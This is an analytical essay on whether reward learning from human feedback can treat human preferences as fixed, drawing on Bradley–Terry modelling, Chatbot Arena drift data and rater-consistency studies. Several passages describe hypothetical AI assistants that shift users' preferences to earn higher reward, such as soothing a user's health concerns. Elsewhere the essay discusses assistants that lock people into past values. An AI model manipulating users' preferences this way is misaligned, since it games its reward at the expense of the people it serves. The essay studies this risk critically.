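# When can reward learning safely treat human preferences as fixed?

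## What does reward learning assume about preferences, and what would make the assumption harmless?

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgments. Developers use those judgments to infer a function that scores a system's behaviour, then train the system to score well on it. This suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

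Most of these methods make the stationary-preference assumption, which is that the preferences behind the judgments stay the same while developers collect the judgments and train on them, and while people use the result. Taken literally, the assumption is false because, as Lambert writes, "human preferences constantly drift". Whether it does any damage depends on what counts as damage and over what period.

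### From a comparison to a trained model

The process starts with a rater, often a paid contractor, who reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer.

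Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To get from choices to numbers they need a theory of how choices depend on scores. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the prompt, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the preference gap, which is measured in log-odds. The rater picks A 50% of the time at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3. A rater who sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer is therefore consistent with the model.

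Fitting means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one unit below. Adding ten points to every score would leave the gaps between scores unchanged, and so the probabilities too. Liu and colleagues point out that we can therefore learn gaps and rankings from comparisons, but never an absolute level.

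Developers then train the language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges the answers at this stage. A penalty with weight τ keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that changes too much may produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

### Where the assumption enters

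Standard reward learning methods don't account for when a rater made a choice. As *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) notes, they learn r(x, a), a score for answer a to prompt x, whereas changing preferences call for r(x, a, t), where t is time. Without t, the methods treat a judgment from January and one from June as two measurements of the same quantity.

Suppose raters preferred blunt answers to gentle ones by a gap of 1 in January, and gentle to blunt by the same gap in June. With equal numbers of judgments from each month, the pooled data split evenly, so the reward model learns a gap of zero even though raters had a clear favourite in both months. More generally, Son and colleagues note that a method that ignores time treats such changes as noise in the labels.

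The right answer in the South African example also depends on the date. Until early 2018 it was "Jacob Zuma", and a rater with the same values would have made the opposite choice. Son and colleagues list new information as one cause of drift, along with social influence and changes in who the raters are. The cause makes no difference to the fit, because the gap changes in every case.

The function r also has no term for the policy. Stationarity therefore includes the assumption that nothing the trained system does to its users changes the scores they would give.

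*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes RLHF's central premise as the idea that people's preferences are "stable, immediately evaluable judgments". Few practitioners would defend the word "stable", but the field acts on the belief that changes in preference do no harm. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) sorts the method's premises into explicit assumptions and unspoken presumptions. Fixed preferences are on neither list, but the presumptions include the idea that reward functions remain an effective training target when preferences shift across time and context.

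### Noise, background drift and induced drift

A judgment can change for several reasons, and they bear on the assumption in different ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food.

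Alice may have had a long day and would go back to salad tomorrow. That would be rater noise, meaning variation that reflects no lasting change, such as slips, fatigue and near-ties. Or her health may have recovered, so diet no longer worries her. That would be background drift, a lasting change in preference that would have happened without the assistant. In a more worrying explanation from Carroll and colleagues, the assistant was trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction and learned that soothing her health concerns pleased her more than encouraging good habits did. She ends up content with what she had once asked it to refuse. That would be induced drift, a lasting change caused by the system.

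The fast-food order and its record in a dataset look the same in every version, but the right response differs. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moral Change or Noise?* that an AI system should follow a genuine change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness or inattention. Even when the change is genuine, they leave open whether the system should serve the earlier preference, the later one, or neither.

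*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models a society in which each person's values change through random exploration and the pull of neighbours, surrounding conditions and a personal AI assistant. Only the assistant's pull is directly induced drift, though if the neighbours also have assistants, some of their pull comes indirectly from AI. The assistant's term is α(M − V), where V is the person's present values, M is the assistant's running average of their past values, and α is the strength of its influence. Because M lags behind V, the assistant pulls people back towards their earlier values. AI can therefore also influence people by preventing background drift, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in.

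### Four spans of time

"Preferences do not change" means little without a period attached. Reward learning involves four, and the assumption asks for something different in each.

| Span | What happens | What the assumption requires |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting judgments | Raters compare answers | The last batch reflects the same preferences as the first |
| Training | Developers fit the reward model and train the policy | Nothing shifts between the last judgment and release |
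| Use | People interact with the released model | Users keep their preferences, even under the model's influence |
| Succession of models | Developers gather new judgments and release the next model | Earlier models have not altered what the new judgments express |

Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for collecting preference data, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Larger contracts vary considerably. Raters' preferences may change even within six weeks, and Lambert and colleagues raise the possibility that labelling many examples in a row shifts them. During training, by contrast, only the reward model scores the policy's outputs, so there is no person for the policy to influence.

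The spans also overlap in practice. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers and asked which they preferred, so a company can collect judgments while people use the product. Each cycle of collecting judgments, training a model and releasing it is a generation, and some of the people who judge answers for the next generation will have used the previous one for months.

### What "harmless" can mean

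The strictest reading is a **reward test**, which checks whether the estimated reward is close to people's current reward. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the fitted gap between any two answers should be close to the gap people would show today. An error of 0.2 in this gap turns an even split into 55 to 45, and a 95% preference into a 94% one.

Developers care more about what the system does, which suggests a **ranking test** of whether the order of the answers, and with it the trained behaviour, is unchanged. This test can hold where the reward test fails. If people once preferred A to B by a gap of 2 and now prefer it by 0.5, the reward model has a large error, but a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer behaves exactly as before. The reverse happens with near-ties, where a change in the gap from +0.1 to −0.1 is a small error in the reward but reverses the ranking.

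In practice, however, the penalty keeps a policy from always choosing the top answer. In the standard objective, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ). If the starting odds are even and the penalty weight τ is 0.05, a gap of 0.1, at which raters split roughly 52 to 48, makes the policy choose A 88% of the time. A gap of −0.1 makes it choose A 12% of the time. Training can therefore turn a change that raters would hardly notice into a large change in behaviour. With a heavier penalty, the sizes of the gaps matter too. At τ = 1, a fall in the gap from 2 to 0.5 should cut A's share from 88% to 62%, even though A still ranks first.

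The reward and ranking tests both measure the system against what people want now, which may not be enough. After the assistant has soothed Alice, for example, a reward model fitted to her latest judgments would be accurate and would rank her options correctly. An **influence test** checks whether the system has changed people's preferences in ways they would have objected to beforehand. Ordinary background drift in preferences can make a system fail the reward and ranking tests, but it cannot make the system fail the influence test unless the system interferes with that drift.

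People may object to how a preference changes as well as to the result. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) separates people's preferences about what they will want in future from their preferences about how their wants form. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for vegetables by learning to cook, but resent acquiring it through hidden nudges. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) partly makes the test practical by estimating, before deployment, how a recommender would shift its users' preferences, defining a set of "safe shifts", and penalising the rest. The experiments were simulated because checking the estimates required knowing users' true preferences. Better measurement would still not settle which version of a person has authority. Carroll and colleagues, who study decision processes in which the reward function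 itself can change, conclude that this choice is normative.

### Three claims in the same words

Philosophers of economics have long argued about when a false assumption is acceptable. Milton Friedman held that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981) replied in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* by distinguishing three types of assumption. "Preferences are fixed" can be any of the three.

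The assumption that preferences are fixed can be a negligibility assumption, a claim that some factor has too little effect to matter. A physicist who calculates the fall of a cannonball as if in a vacuum knows that there is air. According to Mäki's *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, the physicist is really claiming that air resistance makes a negligible difference for the purpose at hand, and that claim has to be true. It is false for a feather. In reward learning, the claim would be that preferences do change, but too little to spoil the result. Evidence can refute this. But negligibility is relative to a purpose, as Hindriks (2005) notes in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, so the claim is incomplete until someone specifies which test it should pass and over what period. The presumption that Lambert and colleagues identified is a negligibility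 assumption that specifies neither.

As a domain assumption, the same sentence means that reward learning works for preferences that don't change. It may fail for other preferences, so a developer has to show that the ones involved in a given use are stable. Judging whether a summary omits the main point seems a plausible candidate, while advice on whether to change career seems a much weaker one.

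A heuristic assumption only simplifies the reasoning. "Take preferences as fixed for now" is a sensible way to begin a derivation, but no measurement could refute it, so it can't support releasing a product. Hindriks prefers the term "tractability assumption", meaning one that makes a problem solvable. Fixed preferences also fit this description, because learning a separate reward function for every week would leave each one with a fraction of the data.

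Musgrave conjectured that under criticism a negligibility assumption may turn into a domain assumption, and then into a mere heuristic, without anyone noticing. The same could happen in reward learning. A developer might first say that preference drift is too small to matter. If shown drift in political opinions, the developer might answer that the method was only ever meant for style and helpfulness. If shown drift in those too, the developer might say that all models simplify, having by then abandoned the original reason for calling the system harmless.

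### The case for and the case against

The assumption may be harmless when preference data is collected quickly and is noisy. Six weeks of collection leave little time for preferences to change, and the policy doesn't interact with users during training. Raters are also inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 people to make the same choices between hypothetical kidney patients several times over up to two weeks, and participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average. According to figures Lambert and colleagues compiled in 2023, reward models agreed with human judgments only about 60 to 75% of the time. A slow shift in preferences would be hard to detect among errors that large, and it wouldn't affect a policy that picks the top answer until it reversed a ranking. Developers can also collect new judgments for each new model, which limits how long any error lasts.

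The case against treating preferences as fixed is that quadrupling the number of independent judgments halves the random error in an estimate but does not reduce a shift that all the raters share. Fresh judgments don't solve this if the previous model has already influenced the people who give them, because the next model then learns the altered preferences as though they were the users' own, and may change them further. Longer interactions give a system more to gain from changing what its users reward, and Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods may already encourage such influence. More persuasive systems would shift preferences further each time. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants that keep pulling people towards their past values create the opposite problem by holding a population to norms that no longer suit its circumstances.

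## Is a single training run too short for preferences to change?

According to the argument that a training run is too short for drift to matter, developers gather judgments over weeks or months, and people's preferences about AI answers change little in that time. A single fixed reward function would therefore fit all the judgments.

Even if each step holds, the conclusion applies only to the judgments used to fit the reward. Developers also want the reward to match what people want when they use the model, so the relevant period runs from the oldest judgment to the last day of use.

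### From collection to retirement

Recent efforts to collect preference data have been fairly short. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in five countries compared answers in two waves. The first lasted about three and a half weeks in April and May 2025, and the second two and a half weeks that autumn. Another public dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare answers from two anonymous models. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), visitors cast the dataset's roughly 136,000 votes between 17 April and 25 July 2025.

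Training is usually shorter still. The largest version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 56 days to train, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). For 47 of those days the model learned to predict text, which uses no judgments of its answers. Post-training, which includes the preference training, took about nine days, although the developers later continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce an improved release. *RedSage* (2026) reports that preference training for a smaller cybersecurity model took about 8 of 134 total training hours.

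A full cycle of training, collecting votes and retraining can fit into about two weeks. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents trained the same base model for six days. The public then voted on the results for four days, and the agents had three more days to retrain their models using the votes.

The first premise therefore holds for a developer who collects new judgments and trains on them immediately, but many developers reuse old ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) presents a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA. Annotation began in August 2024, and some of the prompts date from before April 2023. NVIDIA has since used these judgments and the 2025 Arena votes to train reward models for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). When the last of these papers came out in April 2026,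 the oldest judgments were about 20 months old.

Researchers train on older preference data. Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless comparisons in April 2022, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) still uses the helpful half as its main training set. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from October, lists the comparisons among the best-known preference datasets. Old judgments do little harm in a paper that only compares training methods, because nobody releases the resulting model as a product. Companies also update their data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA added newly collected preferences to a mixture similar to the one used for the previous generation.

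Companies may also keep feedback from their own users for years. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* extended retention to five years for chats that users allow Anthropic to train on and for feedback they submit about Claude's answers. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic's reason was that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. The five-year limit makes it possible for Anthropic to train on five-year-old feedback, but doesn't show that it does.

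Released models then stay in use for some time. OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, was still answering visitors on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. If a developer trains a model on judgments up to 20 months old and people use it for a year, the oldest judgments will be more than two and a half years old by the end of that year.

At the other extreme, some products retrain on live feedback within hours. The code editor Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They say that most other providers use static datasets or paid labellers and release a model every few months. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its model for larger coding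 tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

Nobody's taste in code changes much in five hours, so the second premise is almost trivially true of each cycle. It is also less reassuring, because at that pace a year would contain about 1,750 cycles. Preferences could still change a lot over the year, depending on how the cycles combine.

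### The same models, judged for over a year

To test the second premise, we need to know whether people judge the same answers differently over time. Complaints that a chatbot has got worse are weak evidence of this, since companies often change the model behind a product name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* by studying models that could not change.

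Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't affect it. They kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor promises not to alter or open models with a single published set of weights. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro" that can refer to different models from month to month.

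This left 2,231 pairs of models. The analysis gives each pair its own baseline and measures how the votes on that pair changed over time, so differences in quality between models can't produce a trend. Any trend has to come from the voters, their prompts, the way the site ran the models, or the design of the voting page.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ties stayed level, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes that would otherwise have picked a winner.

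When voters picked a winner, they chose much as before. The stronger model, the one with the better overall record on the site, won about two-thirds of these votes. The estimated trend in its share in 2024 was 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over seven months, which corresponds to less than 0.1 in the average preference gap. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

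The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell in the first months to as much as 9.4 points below its May level, then settled about 5 points below that level from December. The fall may mean little, because only 8% of the votes date from 2023 and the early ones involved a small set of models. But it limits the evidence for stable comparisons to roughly nine months, which is longer than most collection efforts but much shorter than the time over which a dataset is reused.

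Chen and colleagues then tested other explanations for the rise in rejections. Each row of the table restricts the comparison in a way that should rule out one of them.

| Rival explanation | Restricted comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All fixed pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| People asked harder questions | Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 | 0.17 |
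| The site ran the models differently | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| The voting page changed | Periods between any two changes to the page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Stricter people joined | The same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Voters met different models | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |

The rise is smaller in some rows but remains in all of them. Changes in the prompts are the hardest explanation to rule out, because the record contains descriptions of the prompts but not their text, and questions classed as easy in both years may still have become more demanding.

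Voters seem to have become stricter, and Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may demand higher quality before they accept an answer, or they may look more closely and notice more faults. The votes don't show which explanation is right. In either case the change looks gradual, since seeing a strong model's answer in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next.

Visitors' standards probably rose because AI improved. A typical Arena model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, but visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of this period as at the start. If using better chatbots raised people's standards, this is induced drift, though few would object to this kind. The data can't confirm that explanation, because Arena's models improved almost steadily over time and many other things changed steadily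 too.

### What a changing crowd does to the evidence

Arena's voters come and go, so a trend in the votes could appear without anyone changing their mind. Only 6% of the voters who judged fixed pairs appear in the record over a month or more, although they cast 29% of the votes. The same-voter rows in the table rely on this minority and identify voters by network address, so several people in one office may count as one voter. Newcomers also contributed to the trend. On the same pair, the chance that a person's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that they arrived.

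The same-voter tests cover only the "both are bad" votes. The stable two-thirds share for the stronger model describes the crowd as a whole, so changes in individual preferences may have cancelled each other out. Individual preferences can change even over short periods, as some participants' did between sessions in the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues. A stable crowd is enough for a developer who fits one reward function to pooled judgments, but a system that learns a separate reward for each user needs each user's preferences to be stable, and the Arena study doesn't show that they are.

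The stability of aggregate preferences also depends on drawing raters from a similar pool each time. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly said that one answer was clearly better, while those from another tended to rate the answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the second group had easier prompts. If the vendor's training explains the difference, a developer who switched vendors between batches would see the measured preferences change even though no individual rater's preferences had changed.

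### Why comparisons cancel a shared shift

The split between drifting rejections and steady comparisons follows from the Bradley–Terry model if people's standards shift in a particular way. Suppose that at time t, a rater's score for every answer moves by the same amount c(t). For a rater who has become stricter, c(t) is negative. Then

P(A beats B at time t) = σ([r(A) + c(t)] − [r(B) + c(t)]) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

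Reward learning from comparisons captures only the gap between a rater's opinions of two answers, so a shift that affects both opinions equally cancels out, however large it is. The shift can differ between raters and prompts. For example, a bad mood, a harsh temperament or a year of using better chatbots can lower a rater's opinion of both answers without affecting which one wins.

There is some evidence that real drift takes this form. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift in rejections using only pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this shift from the model's own results cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, as expected if c(t) is shared.

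The cancellation is exact only when raters have to pick one of the two answers. If they can reject both, a stricter standard changes which comparisons produce a winner. Wang and colleagues discard any comparison in which at least one rater said that neither answer was valid. With stricter raters, this rule would remove more comparisons between weak answers, and the reward model would learn less about ranking them.

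Other developers keep the votes that reject both answers and count each as half a win for both sides, as Huang and colleagues do in their ratings. The fitted gaps then depend on how readily voters reject both answers. On average in 2024, 63.5% of the Arena votes in the fixed-model study picked a winner, and the stronger model won 66.5% of those that involved clearly unequal models. If the remaining votes count as half a win for each side, the stronger model's expected score is 60.5%, a gap of 0.43. Now suppose that 14% of all votes move from picking a winner to rejecting both, and that the stronger model still wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner. Its expected score falls to 58.2% and the gap to 0.33. The ranking stays the same, but the fitted gap shrinks by about a fifth even though voters' choices between the two answers have not changed.

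### What does not cancel

A shift that affects one answer more than the other survives the subtraction. The most plausible case is a change in how much people care about some feature, such as length. Let q be everything else that makes an answer good, ℓ its length, and w(t) the weight that raters give to length at time t. The preference gap is

q(A) − q(B) + w(t) × [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]

If w changes, so does the gap, unless the two answers are equally long.

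The two rounds of voting in RSI Arena illustrate what such a change might look like, but they don't establish that one occurred. Huang and colleagues estimated the weight of answer length separately for each round, and it was 0.17 in the first and 0.39 in the second, only days later. If two answers differed only in length, and by a typical amount, the longer one would win 54% of the time at the first weight and 60% at the second. However, the 95% intervals overlap (−0.04 to 0.37 and 0.24 to 0.56), and the rounds had different voters and answers. For example, one of the ten models went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508.

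Warmth could work the same way. Suppose raters compare a friendly but slightly vague answer with a dry, precise one. Friendliness is worth 0.5 to the first and precision is worth 0.3 to the second, so the friendly answer leads by 0.2. If people tire of chatty assistants and friendliness is then worth only 0.1, the dry answer leads by 0.2. Using comparisons therefore doesn't prevent a change in preferences from reversing the ranking.

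The Arena study could easily miss a change like this. If voters began to care less about length, the stronger model would win more often in pairs where it writes the shorter answer and less often where it writes the longer one. Averaged over all pairs, its share could stay at two-thirds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure can hide offsetting changes. The flat trend is evidence against voters having become generally worse at telling good answers from bad, because that would have pulled the share towards a half in nearly every pair.

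New information also tends to affect one answer and not the other. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* reports a small trial in which eight people rated their own conversations with chatbots and, over two weeks, reconsidered 71 of them after a related event such as a booking. Trust ratings changed most clearly, and mostly fell. Participants attributed this more to things like checking outside sources than to the passage of time. Someone who discovers that a recommended hotel was fully booked thinks less of the answer that recommended it, but has no reason to think less of the other answer.

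### Ratings and thumbs-up data

When people judge one answer at a time, there is no second score to subtract, so c(t) does not cancel. The chance of a thumbs-up at time t is σ(r(A) + c(t)). If 80% of users approve of an answer in January and c falls by 0.5 over the next five months, only 71% will approve of the same answer in June.

This would do little harm if users rated the same mixture of answers in both months, because all the scores would fall together and the ranking would stay the same. But the mixture usually changes, since each new model writes differently. Suppose a company releases a more concise model in spring, and its answers are exactly as good as the old model's. The old style was rated in January and the new style in June, so a reward model that ignores dates would assign conciseness a value of −0.5. The developer would then train the next model to avoid concise answers.

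Rejections of unchanged models on Arena rose by 1.71 points a month. At that rate, this kind of error would grow by about 2.4 points during a six-week collection contract and by about 21 over a year. Chen and colleagues warn that an absolute label from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024. A training run's short span therefore protects ratings less than it protects comparisons, and reusing old ratings is riskier than reusing old comparisons.

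Cursor Tab's feedback is of this absolute kind, because a programmer accepts or rejects one suggestion at a time. To illustrate the method, Jackson and colleagues give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If programmers accept a type of suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. If programmers become stricter about everything and p falls from 30% to 20%, the average reward falls from +0.05 to −0.05, and the system learns to stop making the suggestion.

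Developers can restore some of the protection by turning ratings into comparisons. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a short-video recommender that trains on streaming data and scores each video by how long the user watched it relative to videos of similar length in that user's history. If someone starts watching everything for less time, new videos score badly only until the history reflects the change. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a few fixed models in the evaluation and measuring everything else against them, but add that a company shouldn't remove all drift, since users' needs may really have grown. Cursor's stricter programmers, for example, want fewer suggestions than before, and a system that corrected for their strictness would keep interrupting them.

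## Can drift be told apart from rater noise, and which is larger?

The Chatbot Arena votes show the preferences of a crowd, which can stay the same overall while individual members change their minds. Finding out whether individuals change requires showing the same person the same comparison twice. A different answer the second time could be either rater noise or drift, a real change of mind. Noise causes about as many contradictions after ten minutes as after ten weeks, whereas drift causes more as the interval grows. Separating the two therefore requires repeats at more than one interval.

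### How often raters agree with themselves

People hardly ever judge the same output twice in the most widely used preference datasets, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

One recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer came from a model that had seen personal details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time.

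This doesn't mean that a rater picks her favourite only 68% of the time. If she picks it with probability p on each occasion, her two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because she can pick the favourite twice or the other answer twice. Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.80. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a preference gap of about 1.4. The same calculation works for the pairs that participants had first called "much better" or "slightly better", if we treat all pairs in a row as having the same gap.

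| First judgment | Same side after three days | Implied chance of picking the favourite | Implied preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 71% | 0.9 |
| Much better | 73.9% | 85% | 1.7 |
| All | 68.0% | 80% | 1.4 |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern for noise, with more contradictions where the gap is small. The figures are rough. With 75 judgments, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and it is larger once we account for the judgments coming from only ten people. A switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so some of the other 32% were cases where the participant's preference had only weakened. The researchers had picked the pairs of answers that differed most, so the answers being compared were not near-identical.

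Ratings of single answers are noisy too. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, the dataset with the South African president example, for cases where one person had scored almost identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers to help. This person's preference seems unlikely to have changed twice. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.

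People can also fail to notice when someone swaps their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to object 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer for qualities they had just passed over. Many of these choices evidently did not reflect firm convictions.

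### Why disagreement between people is a different quantity

Most published figures on the reliability of preference data compare different people judging the same pair. Agreement is often poor. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, experts spent over an hour on each comparison and still agreed only 71% of the time. People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where chance would give about 50%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time, although they could declare a tie, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. These figures are no better than older ones. In 2022, Anthropic reported 63% agreement between researchers and raters for its Helpful and Harmless comparisons, and Wu's participants matched that dataset's labels 56.1%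 of the time.

Not all of this disagreement is noise. Suppose half the raters like detailed answers and half like short ones, and each picks their favourite style 95% of the time. A rater shown the same pair of answers twice would agree with herself 90.5% of the time. Two raters chosen at random would agree only 50% of the time, because half the time they would prefer opposite styles. Someone who saw only the 50% figure would conclude that the judgments were worthless.

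Real raters have different tastes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, asking them to choose between answers written to express different values, and opinion varied widely within every country. Some users might want a chatbot to answer a message about grief by affirming their faith, while others might want a secular reply. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and attributed over 75% of the disagreements to influences such as wordiness, technical level and ambiguous requests. For example, raters disagreed over whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved a 356-word answer or a 53-word one.

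Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. Their evidence is suggestive, but each person judged each pair only once. A rater who preferred the 53-word answer might have chosen the longer one the next day. To show that a difference in taste is stable, researchers need several judgments from each person. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports such data from a different task, in which people rated emotional scenarios. The researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and measured how that person departed from the other raters in each half. The departures in the two halves correlated at 0.66, so much of the disagreement came from consistent differences between people.

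*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight raters of AI text agreed with their own earlier scores and with each other, although they judged how similar two answers were rather than which was better. When raters saw a pair again after a delay, they gave the same score on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the type of similarity, and never changed a score by more than one point. Agreement between raters was much weaker, at 0.33 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

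Reported agreement also depends on which judgments the developers keep. Weighted kappa, a common measure for preference data, again runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation, they found a kappa of 0.268 in one of their datasets and 0.389 in the other, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. By contrast, Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference.

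*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) shows how NVIDIA reached a similar figure for an earlier dataset. Keeping only the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropping pairs on which raters still disagreed widely brought kappa to 0.843. Dropping ties as well raised it to 0.878. This filtering is a reasonable way to prepare training data, but the resulting kappa describes only the judgments that were kept, so it is a poor measure of how noisy people are.

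### The same kidney choices over two weeks

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to follow individuals over repeated sessions. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents, past crimes and expected years of life gained, and decided who should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

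Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients each time to make the repeats hard to recognise. In the two simplest scenarios, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four features favoured each patient.

The reported 6–20% instability is the share of answers that departed from a person's usual choice in a scenario. The same conversion turns it into a share of matching pairs. If someone departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, 68% of her pairs of answers match, which happens to equal the three-day figure for AI answers. At 6%, 89% of pairs match.

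The measure also makes people look steadier than they are. A participant with three sessions saw each repeated scenario six times. Someone who flipped a coin each time would still end up with a "usual" choice, and would depart from it about 34% of the time on average, not 50%. An instability of 20% is thus more than half of what random choices would produce.

Showing each scenario twice within a session was a good way to separate noise from drift, because a participant who contradicts herself within 22 minutes has almost certainly not undergone a lasting change of values. If people contradicted themselves 15% of the time both within and between sessions, there would be no sign of drift. If the rate between sessions were 25%, something would have changed, though it might only be the day's mood. Only a higher rate between distant sessions than between neighbouring ones would suggest drift.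 But the published measure pools all the showings, and Keswani and colleagues don't report the rates within and between sessions separately. Their data are public, so other researchers could calculate both.

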